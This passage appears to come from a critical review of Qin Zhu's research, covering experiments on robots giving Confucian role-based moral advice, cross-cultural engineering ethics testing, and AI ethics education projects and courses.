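The team had predicted that both reminders would help and that the norm-based one would help more because the interaction was short. Only the role-based reminder improved accuracy, and only in Experiment 4. People who heard it made about four fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, while the other two groups hardly changed. In Experiment 2, the role-based reminder also improved people's attitudes to careful work (Bayes factor 3.1). The reminders did not make people spend longer on the task, feel stronger social pressure to do it well, or intend to work harder in future.

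Wen and colleagues suggested from this that reflection strengthens role-based language. In Experiment 4, people answered questions about their work between the robot's message and the second count, so the survey may have made them think about their role. The team also suggested that practice helps people take up a role. In Experiment 2, people did the second count before the survey, and acting as careful workers may have improved their attitudes. The team linked both suggestions to the Confucian cycle of observation, reflection and practice.

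The researchers offered both explanations after seeing the results. They made sixteen main comparisons across the four experiments, and the evidence favored an effect in only two, so they acknowledged that chance could account for some of their findings. Experiment 1 also put a survey between the message and the second count, but showed no improvement. The researchers argued that its earlier survey had already made people careful before the first count, which is possible but hard to check with 18 or 19 people in each group. The survey also mentioned being paid to do a job, which was closer to the role-based reminder than to the norm-based one.

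The team tested the first suggestion properly in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 119 people through Prolific, another website for online studies, and gave each person one of the same two reminders. Half then wrote about what the robot had said and how convincing they found it, taking at least three minutes and writing at least 300 characters for each question.

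People who did this exercise made 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage, compared with 0.2 fewer for those who did not (Bayes factor 34.8). But role-based language had no advantage. The evidence was against a difference between the two reminders (Bayes factor 0.19) and against reflection helping one more than the other (0.26). This result should replace the first suggestion because the experiment tested reflection directly, with an exercise that did not favor either wording.

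It is less clear whether the robot's moral message mattered, because every participant heard a reminder and no group did a writing exercise without one. Six minutes of compulsory writing might make people more careful by giving them a break from counting, or by showing them that the researchers will read their answers. The suggestion about practice is still based on the 48 people in Experiment 2.

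### Asking for donations

The best result for role-based language came from a laboratory experiment. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2023), undergraduates at George Mason University copied handwritten invoices into a computer, and each received nine tickets for a lottery with $50 prizes. Pepper, a humanoid robot in the same room, then described a charity event for struggling students and encouraged the participants to donate tickets. The participants decided in private, after the robot had shut down.

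The rule-based advice was that helping people in need is morally right. The role-based advice was that participants had responsibilities as George Mason students, and that a friend or a friend's friend might need help. Among the 61 students whose data the researchers kept, the median donation was seven tickets after role-based advice and four after rule-based advice.

The difference in donations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.1. No group went without advice, so the researchers can't tell whether role-based advice raised donations or rule-based advice lowered them. The wording may also have affected the result, since the role-based speech asked students to picture a friend in trouble while the rule-based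 one spoke of people in general.

Kim and colleagues also expected students who felt closer to their fellow students to give more. After role-based advice, closeness made no difference, and after rule-based advice, students who felt closer tended to give less (r = −0.61). The students reported their closeness after donating, and the researchers speculated that those who gave little felt guilty and overstated their closeness to make up for it.

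### How far the results generalize

These experiments provide little evidence about how Confucian ideas work in Confucian cultures. The cheating, counting and donation studies mainly recruited people in the United States, and the four counting experiments included only native English speakers. Wen and colleagues thought that East Asians might respond better to role-based language because they know the tradition, but also that an unfamiliar idea might make Americans reflect more. The experiments provide no evidence for either guess.

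The tasks are also very different from the moral life Zhu describes. Most participants watched a video of a robot for a few minutes, and a crowdworker's tie to a researcher is much weaker than the tie between friends or between parent and child. Kim and colleagues chose a cause that helped the donors' own community, and warned that role-based appeals might encourage favoritism when people must choose between their own group and outsiders.

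The counting task also raises an ethical problem, because it used a robot to get more effort out of low-paid workers. Wen and colleagues defended this by saying that many crowdworkers themselves value careful work, but they admitted that companies could use persuasive robots to encourage overwork.

Zhu also co-authored a 2020 study that tested whether people become more polite if they have to say something like "Excuse me" to get a robot's attention. Wen's list of publications includes a 2022 follow-up that Zhu did not co-author. Its title reports that such ostensibly polite phrases discouraged politeness toward both robots and people.

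### Related work without Zhu

Other work from the laboratory comes closer to objections. Wen's doctoral dissertation (2023) described a system that lets a robot reason with role-based norms and explain its decisions in terms of roles. Wen, Williams and Zhao Han had earlier tested the system's explanations on 120 people, measuring their trust in the robot, their confidence that they understood it and how intelligent it seemed to them. How well an explanation worked depended heavily on the situation and the relationships in it, which is a reason not to look for a single best style.

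A robot must also decide how harsh to be. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, proposed a simple model in which the value of a response is its moral benefit minus its social cost. For each person present, the moral benefit is

|actual severity − severity the person believes| − |actual severity − severity the robot conveys|.

If an insult rates 6 out of 10 for severity and a bystander thinks it rates 2, a robot that conveys a severity of 6 gets a score of 4, while one that overreacts and conveys 9 gets only 1. The social cost is the offender's embarrassment at the response, multiplied by how much the offender cares about each observer's opinion. The model adds up the score and the social cost over everyone present.

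Wen and Williams called the model naive and did not test it on people. They pointed out that embarrassment probably does not grow steadily with the size of the audience, and that a victim may not want a robot to speak for them. The model also counts all shame as harmful, whereas Zhu's work on rebukes treats some shame as good for moral growth. But Wen and Williams warned that robots might look for chances to humiliate people in public if designers valued shame too highly.

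People may also hold robots to a different standard. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked 555 people about an adviser who recommends whether to divert a runaway train, which would kill one miner but save four. About 39% of those who read about a robot adviser rejected the idea of blaming a robot, and the researchers excluded them. The rest blamed robot advisers more than human ones and rated them lower on moral trust (3.7 against 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 7). This lower trust might help explain why role-based advice reduced cheating only when a human gave it.

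Wen has since worked on robots that use large language models, and in 2024 published a paper with Francis Ferraro and Cynthia Matuszek on using GPT-4 as a moral reasoner for rejecting commands. In the experiments on moral advice in papers Zhu co-authored, the robots recited fixed lines and participants had no way to argue with them. A robot with a language model could answer objections and adapt its reasons to the person, which might make it more persuasive or provoke more resistance.

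## Interviews, surveys and teaching studies with engineers and students

Zhu's research on engineers and students examines how engineers handle moral problems at work, how students' moral thinking develops, and whether ethics courses make any difference. It covers longer periods than most of the robot experiments, which measured what people did a few minutes after hearing a robot speak.

### Chinese engineers at work

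Zhu studied 19 practicing Chinese engineers, most of whom had worked with foreigners, for his Purdue dissertation, *Working Effectively with Confucian Engineers*, which Brent Jesiek advised. He thought researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to the daily work of engineers in China. Research on "global competency", the ability to work with engineers from other countries, also tended to treat it as a general skill, separate from any particular country or technical task.

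Zhu interviewed the engineers about their work and its political setting. He also gave them 14 hypothetical situations in which engineers from different cultures had to work together, and asked how they would handle each one. He used a "think-aloud" method, in which the engineers voiced their thoughts as they worked through each situation, so that he could hear their reasons as well as their answers. He wanted to connect the strategies they thought effective with the cultural values in their everyday work.

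Zhu offered the dissertation as a template for studying engineers in other non-Western countries. With nineteen participants, the study could show what kinds of reasons Chinese engineers give, but not how common those reasons are. Because all the participants were Chinese, it also couldn't establish that a reason was distinctively Chinese, let alone Confucian.

In *Practicing Engineering Ethics in Global Context*, Zhu and Jesiek (2020) compared experts, such as experienced engineers, with novices, such as undergraduates and people early in their careers. Both groups wrote answers to problems from a collection of 27 ethical problems set in China, France, Germany, India, Japan and Mexico. In one, an engineer at a newly acquired plant near Shanghai finds that most workers ignore the rule on safety glasses, despite signs, a ready supply of glasses and personal reminders. In another, a Chinese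 manufacturer wants to change the plastic in a medical device. The test data look good, but the English documents are hard to follow and an engineer is under pressure to approve the change.

The experts used specific cultural knowledge and sensitivity that the novices largely lacked. This suggests students need to learn about particular countries as well as general principles. However, the experts also had more engineering experience, and a written answer doesn't show what someone would do in the plant.

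### Testing students in three countries

In 2021, Zhu and Rockwell Clancy, who works on technology ethics and moral psychology, began a five-year study at Mines, the University of Pittsburgh, Delft University of Technology and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They planned to follow engineering students throughout their degrees. Zhu told Leonas that researchers usually test Western tools on WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations, and the study addresses this concern. For example, Americans may not learn best from lectures, but lectures might prompt deeper reflection in students from cultures with a Confucian heritage.

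The study measures both moral reasoning and moral intuition. Reasoning means slowly applying principles to a problem, while an intuition is a quick reaction, closer to an emotion. To measure reasoning, the team uses the Engineering and Science Issues Test, which presents six dilemmas. For each dilemma, students choose a course of action, rate twelve considerations and pick the four most important. The test sorts these considerations into three kinds, following the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Preconventional considerations concern the student's own interests, conventional ones concern laws and social order, and postconventional ones concern universal principles such as justice. The main score, N2, goes up when students choose postconventional considerations and down when they choose preconventional ones.

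The team measures moral intuitions with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Students rate how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity matter to them when they judge right and wrong. Researchers group care and fairness because both protect individuals, and group the other three because they bind people into communities.

The reasoning test could give misleading results across cultures because it ranks the three kinds of reasons. A student who worries about loyalty or authority can score lower than one who worries about justice, and the score alone doesn't show whether the first student reasons badly or has a different moral outlook. US citizens and political liberals tend to score higher. In *Exploring the Relations between Ethical Reasoning and Moral Intuitions*, Clancy, Zhu and colleagues (2022) warned that courses built around such reasoning could put students from China and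 India at a disadvantage.

The same paper reports results for 454 first-year students who took both tests in fall 2021. The table shows how strongly each group of intuitions correlated with the N2 score, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Country | Students | Correlation of N2 with care and fairness | Correlation of N2 with loyalty, authority and sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 341 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
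| Netherlands | 41 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| China | 72 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

Only the American correlations were statistically significant. Clancy and colleagues concluded that intuitions and reasoning were most closely linked in the United States, less so in the Netherlands and not at all in China. The samples are too uneven to fully support this conclusion. In the Chinese group, even a correlation of −0.31 between two kinds of reasoning was not significant, so a link as strong as the American one would not have been either. The Chinese and American figures are fairly close for loyalty, authority and sanctity, but the contrast for care and fairness is larger and harder to attribute to sample size. The team had not yet accounted for students' religion or politics.

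The team had added the questionnaire on intuitions partly because the reasoning test might be biased, but the questionnaire worked poorly for the Chinese students. Its two groups of intuitions were uncorrelated among Americans (0.00) but strongly correlated among Chinese students (0.61). Chinese students who care about fairness may also care about authority and sanctity, or some students may have given everything high ratings.

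The researchers were more satisfied with the reasoning test because the three kinds of reasoning were negatively correlated in every country. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because students pick only four considerations per dilemma. Picking more of one kind leaves less room for the others, so the scores tend to be negatively correlated whatever the students think.

Older data from Shanghai do show a link between moral intuitions and ethical reasoning. Clancy and Zhu reported them in an article with almost the same title, *Exploring the relations between ethical reasoning and moral intuitions*. It covers 99 students who took both tests at the start and end of a course on global engineering ethics in 2019 or 2020. Students who put more weight on care and fairness chose more postconventional considerations, both before the course (a correlation of 0.27) and after it (0.40). Among the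 Chinese first-years of 2021, this correlation was zero. The 99 students were mostly further into their degrees, and they studied and took the tests in English at an institute modeled on the University of Michigan. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

The course began with cases from around the world and had students reason from them toward principles, instead of starting with Western theories. It seemed to work, as the average N2 score rose from 2.40 to 3.37. That was close to the average of an earlier American sample, which rose from 2.97 to 3.41 after ethics teaching. Concern for fairness and loyalty also rose. But the study had no comparison group of Shanghai students who did not take the course. Students who had studied ethics before started with scores no higher than those who had not, so either the earlier teaching had not worked or its effects had faded.

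Language might also affect the scores. In *Ethical Reasoning, Moral Intuitions, and Foreign Language in Global Engineering Education*, Clancy, Zhu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 47 students to take the tests in English or their native language. The average N2 score was 3.04 in English and 2.13 in the native language (p = 0.06), a gap nearly as large as the gain from the Shanghai course. Students tested in English also cared less about sanctity (p = 0.02). If language matters this much, comparisons between countries could be badly misleading. However, the sample was small and the team made nine comparisons. Only one student answered in Mandarin, so the finding is mainly about Dutch students.

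These results come from a single point in time or a single course, so they don't show how the same students change over a whole degree. In *Investigating the Effects of Culture and Education on Ethical Reasoning and Dispositions*, Zhu, Streiner and colleagues (2023) reported that they had begun analyzing the second year of data. They also wanted to compare how courses, activities outside class and universities affect students' ethical development.

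### What ethics teaching is for

Test scores matter less if reasoning has little effect on conduct. Clancy and Gammon (2021) argued in *The Ultimate Goal of Ethics Education Should Be More Ethical Behaviors* that ethics education should ultimately aim to improve behavior, and Clancy and Zhu (2023) developed the case in *Why Should Ethical Behaviors Be the Ultimate Goal of Engineering Ethics Education?* Their main reason is that engineers affect the public only through what they do. They argue that a civil engineer's knowledge of ethics means little if the building collapses, and that it doesn't matter whether an engineer who brings a cleaner car to market ever thought about ethics. They think behavior is especially important in engineering because engineers' work can affect billions of people, often far away and much later.

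The practical objection is that nobody knows how to measure a course's effect on a career. A proper experiment would teach ethics to some students, withhold it from others and follow both groups for decades, which would be very expensive and unfair to the second group. Clancy and Zhu propose measuring proxies, such as awareness or motivation, and using psychology to find out which predict behavior. But researchers can only validate a proxy by observing some behavior, so this only partly solves the problem.

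Moral reasoning, the usual proxy for good conduct, does not look promising. Clancy and Zhu cite research that found no evidence that professional ethicists behave better than other people. They also cite a study in which engineering students' reasoning improved over two years while they reported more dishonesty. These findings make it hard to treat a higher N2 score as success, though Clancy and Zhu accept that reasoning may be necessary for good conduct even if it is not enough. In *Two Criticisms of Engineering Ethics Assessment*, Clancy, Luo and colleagues go further. They call measures of moral cognition, which the four-university study depends on, invalid in a broad sense because they measure the wrong goal.

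Another objection is that people disagree about what is ethical, and new technologies raise unsettled problems. A liberal might add that teachers should not impose one view. Clancy and Zhu reply that liberal neutrality is itself a value judgment, that people everywhere care about harm and fairness, and that engineering exists to make life better, which gives engineers a shared standard. The last reply is doubtful. In a later paper, Clancy, Zhu and three colleagues called it contentious to name one goal for every branch of engineering, since civil and computer engineers have so little in common.

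The example of the cleaner car also raises a difficulty, because an engineer who does good without thinking about it may do harm on the next project, and teachers can only influence the habits and judgment that students take with them. Clancy and Zhu partly allow for this by letting teachers keep awareness or reasoning as learning outcomes, provided they judge those outcomes by their contribution to behavior. This makes their position less radical than it first appears, but it still fits awkwardly with Zhu's Confucian work, in which becoming a better person matters in itself. PhilPeople lists a 2025 chapter in which Zhu and Yixiang Shawn Sun criticize engineering education for concentrating on employable skills and neglecting the self.

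Ethics teaching can also do harm. Zhu, Kim and Snieder (2024), in *The Ethics of Engineering Ethics Education*, cite research suggesting that lessons in moral reasoning may help people rationalize bad conduct. They also describe an engineering program that invited first-year students to sign a code of ethics on the wall and then gave them ice cream. One student joked that the ice cream was "in case I had any ethical qualms". The organizers wanted students to commit to ethical ideals but may have taught them that ethics is a formality.

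Zhu and his co-authors think ordinary teaching sends such messages too. Courses that dwell on disasters and bribery imply that ethics means avoiding harm and misconduct, and technical problems with no social setting imply that ethics is someone else's job. Zhu and his colleagues suggest that these hidden lessons might explain why individual ethics classes are reported to succeed while the sociologist Erin Cech found that engineering students' interest in public welfare declined over four years. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

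In *Towards a Psychologically Realist, Culturally Responsive Approach to Engineering Ethics* (2025), Clancy, Zhu and colleagues bring these criticisms together. They say teaching should start from how people actually make moral decisions, including through intuition, habit and pressure from others ("psychologically realist"), and take account of what people in different communities care about ("culturally responsive"). They argue that these aims depend on each other. A teacher who wants to respond to Chinese students but has no evidence about them is likely to fall back on stereotypes, and they warn against "hackneyed appeals" to Confucian values. Zhu and Clancy made a somewhat similar appeal in their own 2022 paper, where they suggested that one pattern in the Chinese scores might reflect a Confucian tendency toward conventional reasoning, without measuring whether the students held Confucian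 beliefs.

The 2025 paper describes two ways to teach ethics across cultures. Teachers can look for principles that everyone shares, at the risk of hiding real differences, or adapt material to each country, at the risk of hiding what people have in common. The paper calls for experiments to determine which works better. It also suggests studying the social norms that govern behavior, doing more fieldwork, and perhaps replacing some ethics classes with projects in which students work with communities.

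The proposal is more a research program than a tested method. Its main example is the Shanghai course, and the only evidence from it so far is scores on the kinds of tests the authors criticize. Psychology also can't settle every question they raise. Studies can show that students in two countries disagree about loyalty, but a teacher must still decide whether an engineer should report a dangerous employer.

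In an interview for Sukel's *How to Become an Ethical Engineer* (2026), Zhu called the idea that professionals decide independently of their organizations "an illusion", because responsibility is spread across the whole organization. He recommended that companies mentor engineers and give them tools for bringing ethics into design decisions.

### From principles to AI systems

Zhu has extended this interest in the workplace to AI companies and other employers of AI engineers. He works with Emad Ali, Dayoung Kim and Hoda Eldardiry, all at Virginia Tech. (Dayoung Kim is a different person from Boyoung Kim, who led the experiments on cheating.) They study "translational ethical competency", the ability to turn a principle such as fairness into a technical decision. For example, an engineer who agrees that a hiring system should be fair still has to choose the training data, decide which errors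 matter most and know when to stop a release.

The team described its progress in *Exploring How AI Engineers Perceive and Develop Translational Ethical Competency* (2026), a poster paper for an engineering education conference that June. The project aims to learn how AI engineers make such decisions, identify the abilities they need, and find out how they acquire them. The team was then working on the first aim and had run a pilot study to check its method of interviewing engineers about how they dealt with ethical problems in design.

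The project's most concrete finding comes from an earlier survey of computing programs around the world, only a third of which required an ethics course. The team reasonably treats this as a gap in students' preparation, but a required course could still teach principles without teaching students how to apply them. The interviews may also miss some of what happens at work, since engineers may not notice the ethical side of a routine choice or may describe their past decisions too favorably.

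In a 2026 paper in the *Bulletin of Science, Technology and Society*, Zhu and five co-authors, including Kim and Eldardiry, classified the roles that people with scientific and technical training play in AI policy. They based the classification on semi-structured interviews, in which researchers prepare questions but can follow up on the answers. This method suits a subject with little earlier research, but it can't show how common each role is or how much influence it brings.

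Zhu leads a third project, on teachers, with two philosophers, Deborah Mower of the University of Mississippi and Glen Miller of Texas A&M University. The project has $400,000 from the National Science Foundation. According to the Center for Practical Ethics' *Mapping AI Ethics Education Through Intervention Types, Faculty Perceptions, and Institutional Contexts*, it will be the first national study of how American colleges and universities teach AI ethics. The team plans to survey programs, interview faculty members and administrators, and combine the results into recommendations.

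The plan should show what colleges teach, why teachers choose it and what resources they lack. It is less suited to showing what makes a course effective, which the center also presents as a gap in the research. The survey and interviews concern programs and staff, so they will not show whether students behave differently after a course, which is the standard Zhu and Clancy proposed in 2023.

### A graduate course on AI and robots

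Zhu's graduate course at Virginia Tech, "The Ethics of AI and Human-Robot Interaction", grew out of a robot ethics course at Mines. *Teaching the Ethics of AI and Robotics to Graduate Students* (Guler, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu co-authored, describes the course's design. Zhu added AI to the course title because AI and robotics increasingly depend on each other but raise partly different problems. For example, a robot's body and voice can lead people to trust or love it, and an algorithm can discriminate against people who never see it.

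The course covers ethics for AI, such as rules on bias, and AI for ethics, the use of machines to improve people's conduct. For the second subject, students read Zhu's studies of robots that give moral advice. Other topics include robot rights, sex robots, climate change, online piecework, and Buddhist and African ideas about whether a machine can be a person. Zhu included non-Western readings partly to expose assumptions in Western ones and partly so that international students could draw on their own backgrounds.

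The course had no textbook. Students posted weekly comments on the readings, led two class discussions, and wrote a research paper and four essays on films, mostly shorts of about five minutes from a robot film festival. They also used chatbots as study companions and wrote about the experience. Students found the chatbots useful for brainstorming, outlines and grammar, but complained about inaccurate answers, missing sources and information that stopped before 2022. Chatbots that search the web have since made the last two complaints less serious, but students still need to check the answers.

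Zhu designed the course for students from many disciplines, but everyone who enrolled came from engineering education. He thought students from other fields would look for such a course in philosophy or computer science, and that graduate programs gave them little reason to take it. Students also struggled with readings written for specialists. The paper is therefore better evidence of the obstacles to teaching across disciplines than of how well the course overcomes them.

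Guler and colleagues report no tests of students' knowledge or skills before and after Zhu's course, and no comparison with other students. In the 2025 paper with Clancy, Zhu and his co-authors mocked evaluations of ethics teaching that rely on remarks such as "Students seemed to get a lot out of the course!" Guler and colleagues avoid that mistake by making no claim about how much students learned. Other teachers can borrow the syllabus, but the account gives them no measure of whether it works.
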